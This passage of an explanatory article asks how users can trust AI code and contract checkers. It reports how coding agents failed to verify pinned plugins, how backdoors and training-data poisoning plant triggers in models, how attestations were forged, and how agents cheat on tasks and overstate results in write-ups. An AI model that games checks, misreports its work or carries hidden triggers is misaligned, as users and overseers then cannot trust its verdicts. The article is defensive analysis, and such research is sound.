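Smart contracts have a similar problem when their owners can replace the code behind a fixed address. The contract at that address passes every call to a second contract, whose address it stores. The Bybit attackers overwrote that stored address. A checker can read the current code and find out who may replace it and how quickly, but its verdict on the code no longer applies once someone replaces it.

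Developers deal with this by "pinning", or locking in the exact version they have reviewed. In software projects, they usually use a commit hash, which identifies one saved version of the code.

The protection works only if something compares the hashes. In AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman reported that four widely used coding agents did not compare them: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents can install plugins, add-ons that run with the developer's own access to files and company systems. A marketplace reviews a plugin and pins the version it reviewed. The agents requested that version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's code repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

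According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless installed plugin with a harmful one without the victim clicking on anything. The attacker would first need control of the plugin's repository, but such takeovers do happen. AIR had earlier counted 925 "skills", another kind of add-on, whose repositories hijackers had taken over or could take over, with 134,000 agents affected.

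*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that makes the agent check which version of the plugin it has installed and stop if it is not the pinned one. Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September, but Microsoft had not. Google said it would not fix the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool. AIR sells a competing marketplace and says its customers were safe, so its account is partly an advertisement, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its main finding.

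A better model would not have helped, because the reviewed version was harmless. The missing step was an exact hash comparison, which ordinary software does reliably. Even a correct comparison covers only the hashed files. If the plugin downloads more code when it runs, someone has to pin and check that code too.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Checking programs also has a mathematical limit. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Never sending money to a stranger is an example of such behavior.

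Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever sends money to a stranger. For any program P, we could then write a new program that runs P with its payments switched off and, if P finishes, sends money to a stranger. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this. If one existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will finish, and then does the opposite.

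A language model is a procedure that a computer carries out, so the theorem applies to it, and no model will ever be right about every program, however large or well trained it is.

A checker can still be right about a particular program, or about nearly all the programs that people actually write. The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, someone could in principle go through every possible state, but even a modest program has far too many. Ethereum charges for each step of a transaction and stops it when the payment runs out, so simulating one transaction always ends. Answering a question about every future transaction remains impractical.

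The theorem also doesn't explain the misses in the experiments above. Cloudflare's staff knew that its 100 scripts were harmful, and Zhu and colleagues had an input that triggered each flaw. Because these questions had known answers, better models or better preparation of the code could improve the results.

Rice's theorem also allows for a checker that never approves a program with the harmful property it checks for. Such a checker approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects all others, including those it can't analyze. It will always reject some harmless programs, however much we improve it. A language model does the reverse if it approves every program in which it finds nothing wrong.

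A user can push a model towards the stricter policy with fixed rules, such as refusing any file that the model has not read in full, any program that runs downloaded code and any contract whose owner can replace it. But strict rules can also block harmless code and legitimate transactions. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a harmless npm package, with over 5,000 downloads a week, that a model flagged merely because it contained encoded code. The rule against replaceable contracts would reject USDC, because its issuer can replace the contract's code, so the user could not even make an ordinary swap of 100 dollars.

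## How does a user know that the model itself has not been tampered with or swapped?

Even when a user submits the complete code with no misleading text in it, the model itself can cause a wrong verdict. Someone may have trained it to misjudge certain inputs. The hosting company may be running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Or the right model's output may list checks that were never carried out.

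### Was the model trained to misjudge certain inputs?

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 such models in *ToxScreen*. Some were safety classifiers, which label a message "safe" or "unsafe", and one trigger was the word "pls". With the most effective backdoor, the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, labelled 96% of harmful messages "safe" when the trigger was present and 8% when it was absent. A code checker with a backdoor like this would approve a harmful contract if the contract's author knew the trigger word and put it in a comment.

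An outsider might be able to plant a backdoor, because developers train models on text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary writing, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make bigger models much harder to poison.

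To get a bad contract approved, a backdoor would have to make the model call a dangerous contract safe while still sounding sensible, not produce gibberish. The experiment doesn't show how many documents that would take. The researchers got similar results with two other behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests, but they planted the harmful-request backdoor during fine-tuning, a later stage of training whose data is harder for an outsider to reach. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but how much depended on how they had planted it.

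A model's supplier controls all of its training, so it can tamper with the model before anyone uses it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier can plant backdoors that nobody can detect with a practical amount of computing. The proofs are about classifiers. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans, and the company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

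Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The company adds a hidden part to the model that reads some of the input's least important digits as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it answers as before. Without the company's signing key, a tester who can only send inputs and read answers has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who has seen several triggering inputs still can't make a new one. The proof assumes only that digital signatures are secure, which every blockchain also assumes when it uses them to authorise transactions.

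Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. They proved this for two simple kinds of model, one based on "random Fourier features" and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. The first proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The second assumes that finding a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network is similarly hard.

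Language models are far more complicated than either. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to them, but only if training ends with a step that scrambles the model to conceal how it works. The proof also needs a stronger assumption, that a very powerful form of scrambling exists. If the assumptions hold, these proofs show that no general test can clear every model from an untrusted supplier, but not that every backdoor in an ordinary language model is undetectable.

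Removing a backdoor without finding it is also difficult. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an outsider who can only add poisoned examples to the training data can't hide a backdoor as well as the model's supplier can. For the attack to work, the training procedure has to learn from the examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models, attacker and defender succeeded or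 failed together. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an attacker has an incentive to keep those rare.

### Can a scanner find a backdoor?

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that can detect a backdoor without being given the trigger. Models memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Given only the special markers that normally structure a conversation, a poisoned model tends to reproduce fragments of those examples, often including the trigger. The scanner tries the fragments in ordinary prompts and checks whether the model focuses on the fragment almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether its answers vary less than usual. Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor as well as the whole trigger does, so the scanner doesn't have to find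 the exact phrase.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. None of the models had more than 14 billion weights.

The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output, such as one that makes a checker answer "safe" whenever it sees the trigger. A backdoor that made the model write a different plausible excuse for each contract would be harder to find. The scanner also depends on memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

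Their alternative is to train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. They tried it on a model that quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The method placed prompts close to the trigger near the top of a list of 518 groups, although it had no information about the trigger. A person still has to read the list and recognise what is odd about it.

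Other results from 2026 are similarly mixed. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 candidate words on their models, and the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. But they had included the trigger among the candidates, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read part of the trigger directly from the weights for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, but an attacker who knew the method could defeat it. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified four of five backdoored models, but it rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it could not clear any model as safe.

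Nearly all these methods need the model's weights. The user of a remote model doesn't have them, and often can't be sure which model is answering.

### Is it the model the provider named?

A host that advertises one model and runs a cheaper one can keep the difference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They tested 24 offerings from three resellers by comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed to match the advertised model, and three more differed substantially from it. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service, but what the resellers sold under that name scored about 37%. These rates probably don't apply to official providers. Of the 17 resellers they identified,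 15 belonged to individuals who did not clearly say who they were.

A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because honest hosts also change settings, such as how random the answers are, what hidden instructions the model receives and whether it reasons before answering. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing audits on honest services that ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Every audit wrongly flagged an honest service in at least one configuration, and three rejected every service that had switched reasoning off. One of the six, from *AgentProv* (2026), identifies a model by the tools it chooses and was designed to avoid the false alarms that audits of text produce.

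The audit in *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for such settings. The auditor sends 200 prompts, then uses a private copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each answer is. A changed setting makes the whole batch more or less likely, so the auditor corrects for that shift and counts the answers that are still very unlikely. Too many such answers suggest that the host is sending some requests to another model. An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models.

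The audit's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute model, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. In another test, the audit almost never detected a substitute that was the previous release of the same model.

This audit is impossible for models such as Claude, whose weights are secret. Lu and colleagues' method works for these models by using the developer's official service as the reference. It compares the suspect service with every permitted configuration and accepts the host's claim only if a single configuration fits all the evidence. On average, it ranked a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service over 99% of the time. But it may miss a change the developer has quietly made to the model, because the reference would change too.

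Audits can catch a host that regularly substitutes models to save money. They are much less likely to catch a host that wants one particular contract approved. That host could run the advertised model for everyone else and alter a single answer, and a sample of 200 other requests would not reveal the change.

### Attestation and proofs of inference

To catch a single altered answer, the user needs evidence about that answer. Some processors can provide it through attestation, a signed statement of which software they have loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When software starts in the chip's protected mode, the chip signs a hash of it. The user's computer sends the code for review only if the signature is valid and the hash matches the one it expects, and it encrypts the code so that the host can't read or change it. The hash has to cover the model's weights as well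 as the program that runs them, and the user needs a trustworthy source for the correct value.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a system of this kind on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Attestation took two to six seconds at the start of each chat. The protection then cut the number of requests the system could handle by 22% for a model with 3 billion weights, but by only 0.3% for one with 32 billion. A loss that small is no reason to go without attestation for a large model. Users still had to trust the chip makers. In this demonstration they also had to trust Microsoft, because the system ran on Microsoft's cloud software, which outsiders can't inspect.

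Large models often need several GPUs, so the links between them must be protected too. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt these links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But on one such system, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that attestation could not yet cover the host software that controls the links.

Attackers can also forge attestations. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They inserted a small circuit board between a computer's memory and its motherboard and recorded the data that passed through. Intel's processors encrypt this data, but the same value at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. By matching these repetitions, the researchers worked out a key that signs attestations. They could then produce valid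 attestations for software running without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own.

Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also take over the core of the operating system. This would stop most intruders, but a dishonest host already controls both the hardware and the operating system. Intel and AMD don't count physical attacks among the threats their chips protect against, and Intel has said that an update can't fix the encryption in current processors. Some services have responded by accepting only chips in known, secure data centres, so their users have to trust whoever guards those buildings.

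A cryptographic proof of inference, similar to a ZK-SNARK, would show that a model with a particular hash produced this answer from this input, so the user would not need to trust the chip. But making such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* describes a compromise that needs less computing, in which a protected processor sends heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU and uses secret random numbers to check the results. The user then has to trust the protected processor.

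Attestation and proofs also require the host's cooperation, and Lu and colleagues observe that users of coding agents get neither. Even a perfect proof would establish only that a certain model gave a certain answer, and it would be just as valid if the model had a backdoor or misread the contract. Proving anything about the contract itself would take a separate proof.

### Does the report describe what the model did?

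A checker that works as an agent may report that it read every file, ran the tests and simulated the transaction, but the user usually sees only the report. Some models cheat by making a task look finished without doing the work. Researchers deliberately taught one model in Haselhorst and colleagues' study ways to cheat on coding tests, such as making the program exit early or creating an object that counts as equal to anything. Models also cheat without being taught to.

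In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are rates of cheating, not of false reports, and these rates may be quite different when a model reviews a contract. But the models still differ enough to make substitution more worrying. If a host swapped Gemini 4 Neon for Gemini 3.8 Flash, its customers would get a model that cheated nearly eight times as often in these tests.

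A model can also do the work and exaggerate the result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated what they had done in their write-ups.

Ordinary software can check much of what a model reports about its work. The program that runs the agent can record every file the model opens, every command it gives and every result it receives. If the model claims to have simulated a transaction and the record contains no simulation, the claim is false. A wallet can also run the simulation itself and show the user the result, so the user doesn't depend on the model's account. But a record can't show that the model understood a file it opened, or that it "considered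 every order of calls". If the host keeps the record, the user still has to trust the host.

### A local model or a remote one?

With a local model, the user can save the weights and check their hash to be sure of using the same model every day. The user can also run scanners on it and keep the records. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* describes Buterin's attempt to work this way. He ran a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights on a laptop with a high-end GPU, and it produced 90 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. A version with 122 billion weights produced only about 20 per second on two other machines, and he finds anything below 50 too slow to be worth using.

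The smaller model wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first try. It could not write a cryptographic function in Vyper, a language for Ethereum contracts, even after repeated corrections. Buterin eventually gave the problem to Claude, which solved it on the first try. The local model also put the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back at 312.5 km instead of 2,768 km.

These are one person's experiences, mostly of writing code rather than checking it, but they suggest that a small model is weakest on unfamiliar contract code, where a user most needs help. Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since GLM-5.1, the model with downloadable weights, found fewer than half as many flaws as GPT-5.5.

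Buterin's compromise is to use remote models for the hard problems and reveal as little as possible to them. The local model would decide when to call a remote one and remove private details from the question. The request would travel through a network that hides its origin, and a cryptographic payment system would prevent the provider from linking it to earlier requests. Buterin also favours attested hardware, though he warns that people break it "all the time".

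He proposes these measures mainly for privacy, but they would also make it harder for a dishonest host to single out one user for a bad verdict. However, a contract that only a few people use can still reveal who is asking, and a host that wants a particular contract approved doesn't need to know who the user is.

For most people, a weak local model's mistakes are probably a greater danger than the possibility that a strong remote model has been tampered with or swapped. Researchers planted all the backdoors in the experiments above, whereas every model misses real flaws. The balance of risk is different for people who approve transfers as large as Bybit's, because a theft of that size could justify spending months breaking into the model's host.

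## How can a user test a checker that knows more than they do?

Users can measure how often a checker misses flaws even if they can't find the flaws themselves or understand the code. They need a set of cases already known to be harmful or harmless, which they mix with the real material they send to the checker. They then count how many harmful cases the checker misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

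Ordinary use can't replace such a test, because users don't see what the checker misses. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that scanned 64,348 new packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. It flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed that 113 of those were malicious. Nobody reviewed the other 64,204, so the number of malicious packages it missed is unknown.

Seeding also gives a rough estimate of how many genuine flaws the checker missed. Suppose someone plants 20 flaws in a program, and the checker reports 18 of them plus 9 genuine flaws. If the genuine flaws are as hard to find as the planted ones, the checker found about 90% of both, so there were about 10 genuine flaws and about one remains. The estimate is unreliable if the genuine flaws are easier or harder to find.

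### Where do the cases come from?

The easiest source of test cases is past vulnerabilities. A public project's history contains the code before and after each repair, which gives a harmful case and an almost identical harmless one. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) used such pairs to test static analysis tools for NIST, the US standards agency. Its discrimination rate is the share of pairs in which a tool flags the flawed version but not the repaired one, so a tool that flags everything scores zero.

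The answer key can be wrong, as the dispute over EVMbench's labels showed. Repaired code may still contain other flaws, so someone competent should check a sample of the cases labeled harmless.

Memorisation is also a worry with language models, as it was with EVMbench. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that the standard public test sets are probably in the models' training data. Evaluators can reduce this risk by checking dates. *JavaVulBench* (2026) separates flaws published before a model's training data ended from those published later. *BenchChecker* (2026) looks for evidence that a project was in the training data, and then for evidence that the project already included the repair when that data was collected.

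*Sifting the Noise* (2026) ran a more direct check, giving three models only the names of cases in a public test set and asking which were vulnerable. The models were right 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. They could still have recognised the code itself, so the paper also tested an agent on flaws from 10 to 12 months after its model's training data ended. The agent still did well.

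Memorisation doesn't always help a checker. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) compared performance on older and newer flaws among 834 samples from Linux and found no measurable advantage on the older ones. A user can't know in advance whether that holds for their checker, so choosing recent flaws is still worth the small effort.

Newly planted flaws avoid the problem, but they may be unrealistic. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, wrote most of the flaws by hand to keep them out of training data, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, describes several of the flaws they planted in his program as crude. One was in the code for an invented protocol called "totallyfineprotocl". Delaitre and colleagues also found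 that tools detected planted and existing flaws at different rates in every program they tried.

*Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* explains that a good test needs realistic code, enough cases and known answers, but each kind of case offers only two. Ordinary production code is realistic and plentiful, but nobody knows all its flaws. Past vulnerabilities are realistic and known, but there are too few of them. Artificial programs are plentiful and have known answers, but they aren't realistic.

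The harmless cases should be difficult too. *RealVuln* (2026) includes 120 pieces of safe code that look dangerous, taken from 26 real projects. Such cases make memorisation less useful, because remembering that a file contains a flaw doesn't help a model recognise the safe code beside it.

### How many cases are enough?

If a checker's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent harmful cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the *m* that makes this chance 5%. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

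| Harmful cases, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A user needs about 300 harmful cases without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1%, or about 475 if the checker misses one. The same bound applies to false alarms, but the user has to count harmless cases instead.

The test cases have to be independent. Three hundred copies of ten flaws with the variable names changed are much closer to ten cases than to three hundred. One case run 100 times, as in Rahman and colleagues' bridge study, counts as one case.

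A percentage alone doesn't show how small a test was. A "95% detection rate" may mean that the checker caught 19 cases out of 20, and a checker with a true miss rate of more than 20% could still get that result.

A small test is much better at exposing a bad checker than at showing that a checker is good. In a test of 20 harmful cases, a checker that misses 20% of such cases has a 99% chance of missing at least one. For a checker that misses 5%, the chance is 64%.

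### How often is an alarm real?

Suppose a company screens 10,000 packages, of which 100 are malicious. Its checker flags 95% of the malicious packages and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged packages, or 16%, are malicious. The checker wrongly flags only a small share of the harmless packages, but there are so many harmless packages that false alarms outnumber real ones five to one. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, 95% of the same checker's alarms would be real. Delaitre and colleagues warn about this difference because artificial test sets often have one safe case for every flawed one.

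An approval lowers the chance that a package is malicious from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. Someone who installs 100 approved packages still has about a 5% chance of installing at least one malicious package.

Malicious packages are probably rarer than this in practice. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on 91,949 new PyPI packages over 37 days. Set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised about 2.2 false alarms. At a rate of 5%, it would have raised over 120 false alarms a day. PyPI once ran its own malware scanner but dropped it after two years because of false alarms.

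The same arithmetic applies to any checker, though neither this detector nor *MalGuard*'s is a language model acting as a user's checker. The user needs to know the checker's two error rates and roughly how common harmful items are among those they submit.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

A checker can pass a seeded test without understanding the flaws it flags. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 114 known vulnerabilities and their repaired versions. Another model compared each stated cause with one that experts had verified. The ten models gave wrong reasoning for 30.3% of their correct verdicts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged a function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and praised the flawed one as "good practice". A developer who followed its advice would have left the flaw in place.

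Newer models have the same problem. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, tested four models on 64 pairs of functions. In each pair, one function had a use-after-free flaw and the other was the same function with the flaw repaired. The last column below is calculated from their rounded figures, so it may be off by a couple of points.

| Model | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Flagged both versions | Flagged only the flawed version |
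|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 49% | 44% | about 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 33% | about 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 46% | 42% | about 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 74% | 58% | about 8% |

GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the flawed functions, but in most of those cases it flagged the repaired version too, so it was evidently reacting to something other than the flaw. The models named the correct type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of the flawed functions. They saw only extracts from each project and had no tools, so an agent that can search the rest of the code might do better.

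Some explanations sound authoritative but are false. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a published vulnerability report, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of these claims were wrong. Users should look up even precise references before trusting them.

The test should therefore require the checker to name the location and cause of each flaw, and count a detection only if both are right. Melo and colleagues scored reasons separately in *SEVRA-BENCH*. Someone who can't read code can check the location, because the repair shows which lines were at fault, but they need an expert or another model to judge the explanation.

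A second model used as a checker needs testing too. Hu and colleagues put models' explanations into a fixed format, then planted errors in them to test different checkers. When a step was deleted, GPT-4.1 detected 10% to 44% of the deletions, depending on the type of flaw. A Mistral model detected at least 94%, but it also raised many false alarms about other parts of the explanations. Fixed software detected 59% to 71% and raised no false alarms on this check.

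### Repeated runs and updates

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the user should run each test case through the checker several times. The average miss rate over those runs is the right measure if the user will ask only once. If an author can resubmit rejected code, the user should instead count whether the checker ever approves it. A checker that catches a flaw 80% of the time has a 67% chance of approving the flawed code at least once in five tries, even if the author changes nothing.

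An old result may not apply to a new version of the model. In the table above, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost the same share of correct verdicts, but the newer model raised fewer false alarms and, by the same calculation, caught about 56% of the flaws, down from 69%. With 64 pairs, part of the difference may be chance. But a user who looked only at the share of correct verdicts would have seen little change, even though missed flaws, the error that costs them money, may have become more common.

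The user should repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. They should also keep some cases in reserve, because a checker whose instructions were adjusted until it passed the same 50 cases may still fail on others. Cases sent to a remote model may also end up in its training data, depending on the provider's terms, so the user should add new ones from time to time.

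### What if an attacker chooses the cases?

The 3/*n* bound applies only to cases like those in the test, so it does not limit how badly the checker does on its worst input. For example, a checker that skips every file over 4 MB could catch all 300 malicious files in a test if they were all smaller than that. The upper bound on its miss rate would be 1%, but it would still miss all the malicious code that an attacker puts in larger files.

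Even without such a blind spot, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same calculation the tester used above. Real attackers can do better by learning from each rejection. If the model is publicly available, they can also practise on their own copy, where the user won't see the failed attempts.

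Montaruli and colleagues rewrote malicious packages without changing what they did, and the packages got past several existing detectors 87% of the time. Training their own detector on such packages made it about 2.5 times as robust, but slightly worse at finding undisguised ones. Since a fix for one kind of attack can make a detector worse at ordinary cases, it is another reason to repeat the ordinary tests.

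To measure this risk, testers have to act as attackers. They start with harmful cases that the checker rejects and get the access a real attacker would have, including the checker's answers and a fixed number of attempts. They then measure the share of these cases they eventually get approved. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' experiment, attackers who could retry got nearly every flaw approved, which shows how far the result can differ from that of an ordinary test. Even this result holds only for those testers and that number of attempts, and a more skilled attacker may do better.

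### Who tests checkers independently?

DARPA's competition was one of the largest independent tests. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real software for planted flaws for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA reported that they found 54. That would be 86% of the 63 planted flaws that Zhang and colleagues count in the scored projects, or 77% of the 70 that DARPA gave as the total in a later recording. The higher total may include flaws in five projects that the organisers did not score. Both rates combine the results of all seven teams, so no single system did this well.

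The competition also tested whether systems raised false alarms. Systems lost points for inaccurate submissions, and one team would have finished second without its penalty. The organisers sent out 13 reports of supposed flaws, eight of which described real flaws. Two teams' systems could judge all 13, and they got 10 and 9 right. A system that called every report real would have got 8 right.

These results are hard to apply to a model in a chat window because each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and its system combined the models with other software. Zhang and colleagues later found that fuzzing alone (running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs) could find 34 of the 63 flaws. Without that comparison, readers could easily have credited the language models with all 54.

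NIST's programmes also fall short of what a user needs. The *SATE VI Report* covers tools run in 2018 and 2019, came out four years later, and warns against using its results to choose a tool. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on secret data, which should prevent memorisation, but its first tasks are image analysis. NIST has also published statistical methods for stating how uncertain a model's score is. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent testing methods "are only beginning to emerge".

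The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), testing guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, leaves out tests in which people actively try to defeat a system. An evaluation could follow that guidance closely and still not measure how the checker handles someone trying to make it give a wrong verdict.

### What a user can do alone

An ordinary user can run a small test on the kind of material they submit. General rankings are a poor substitute for this. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) reports on a comparison of 11 models in which none was reliably best across different types of code. To test a code checker, the user could take 20 recent vulnerabilities, with their repairs, from projects like the ones they use. They should remove the descriptions and turn off web access so that the checker can't look up the answers.

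Payments are easier to test because the user knows what they intended. They can have a wallet tool prepare altered, unsigned copies of a few of their past transactions. One copy might send the money to a different address, and another might change a 100 USDC spending approval to an unlimited one. The user then gives the checker the original request with each version, including the unaltered ones, and counts how often it flags an altered payment and how often it flags a correct one.

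If the checker misses several of 20 altered payments, the user has good reason to stop relying on it. Even if it catches all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of similar payments, which is far too many for someone about to transfer their savings.

Lowering the bound to 1% takes hundreds of independent cases, experts to confirm the answers and skilled people to attack the checker. Few users can pay for that alone, but an independent tester can do it once for everyone who uses the same model, instructions and tools. The tester has to keep the cases secret, because a developer who sees them can train the model to pass. Users then have to trust the tester, but they can ask for the exact version tested, the date, the number of cases of each kind, both error counts and how many attempts the attackers had.

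## Can the model prove its verdict instead of asserting it?

A test measures how often a model is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the contract a user is looking at. If the model supplied evidence for its verdict, and a simple program could check that evidence, the user would not need to know the model's error rate. Even a model that is usually wrong could be useful, because the program would reject its bad evidence.

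### Evidence that a small program can check

This idea is much older than language models. In 1997 George Necula described proof-carrying code, a way for a computer to run a stranger's program safely. The computer's owner sets a safety policy, for example that a program may read and write only its own memory. The stranger sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program which mathematical statement must be true, then checks that the proof establishes it. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the program still obeys the policy. The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how they found the proof.

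The same approach works for ordinary calculations. A certifying algorithm returns an answer along with a certificate that makes the answer easy to check. Suppose a program reports that 7 is the largest whole number that divides both 91 and 35, and adds that 91 × 2 − 35 × 5 = 7. Anyone can confirm that 7 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore 7, so it can't be larger than 7. This check catches any wrong answer, even if the program is full of bugs.

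For claims about software, the certificate is a formal proof, and a program called a proof checker checks it. Two widely used systems, Lean and Rocq, each have a small core that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of a language model because it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Persuasive comments or descriptions also have no effect on a proof checker.

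A model can justify a rejection by showing one working attack, but to justify an approval it must prove that no attack of a certain kind works. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) has much more confidence in bug reports than in announcements of formally verified systems. A person can review a bug report, but a proof depends on definitions that are hard to review, and a mistake in any of them can make the proof worthless.

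### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Proofs about real software used to take a huge amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

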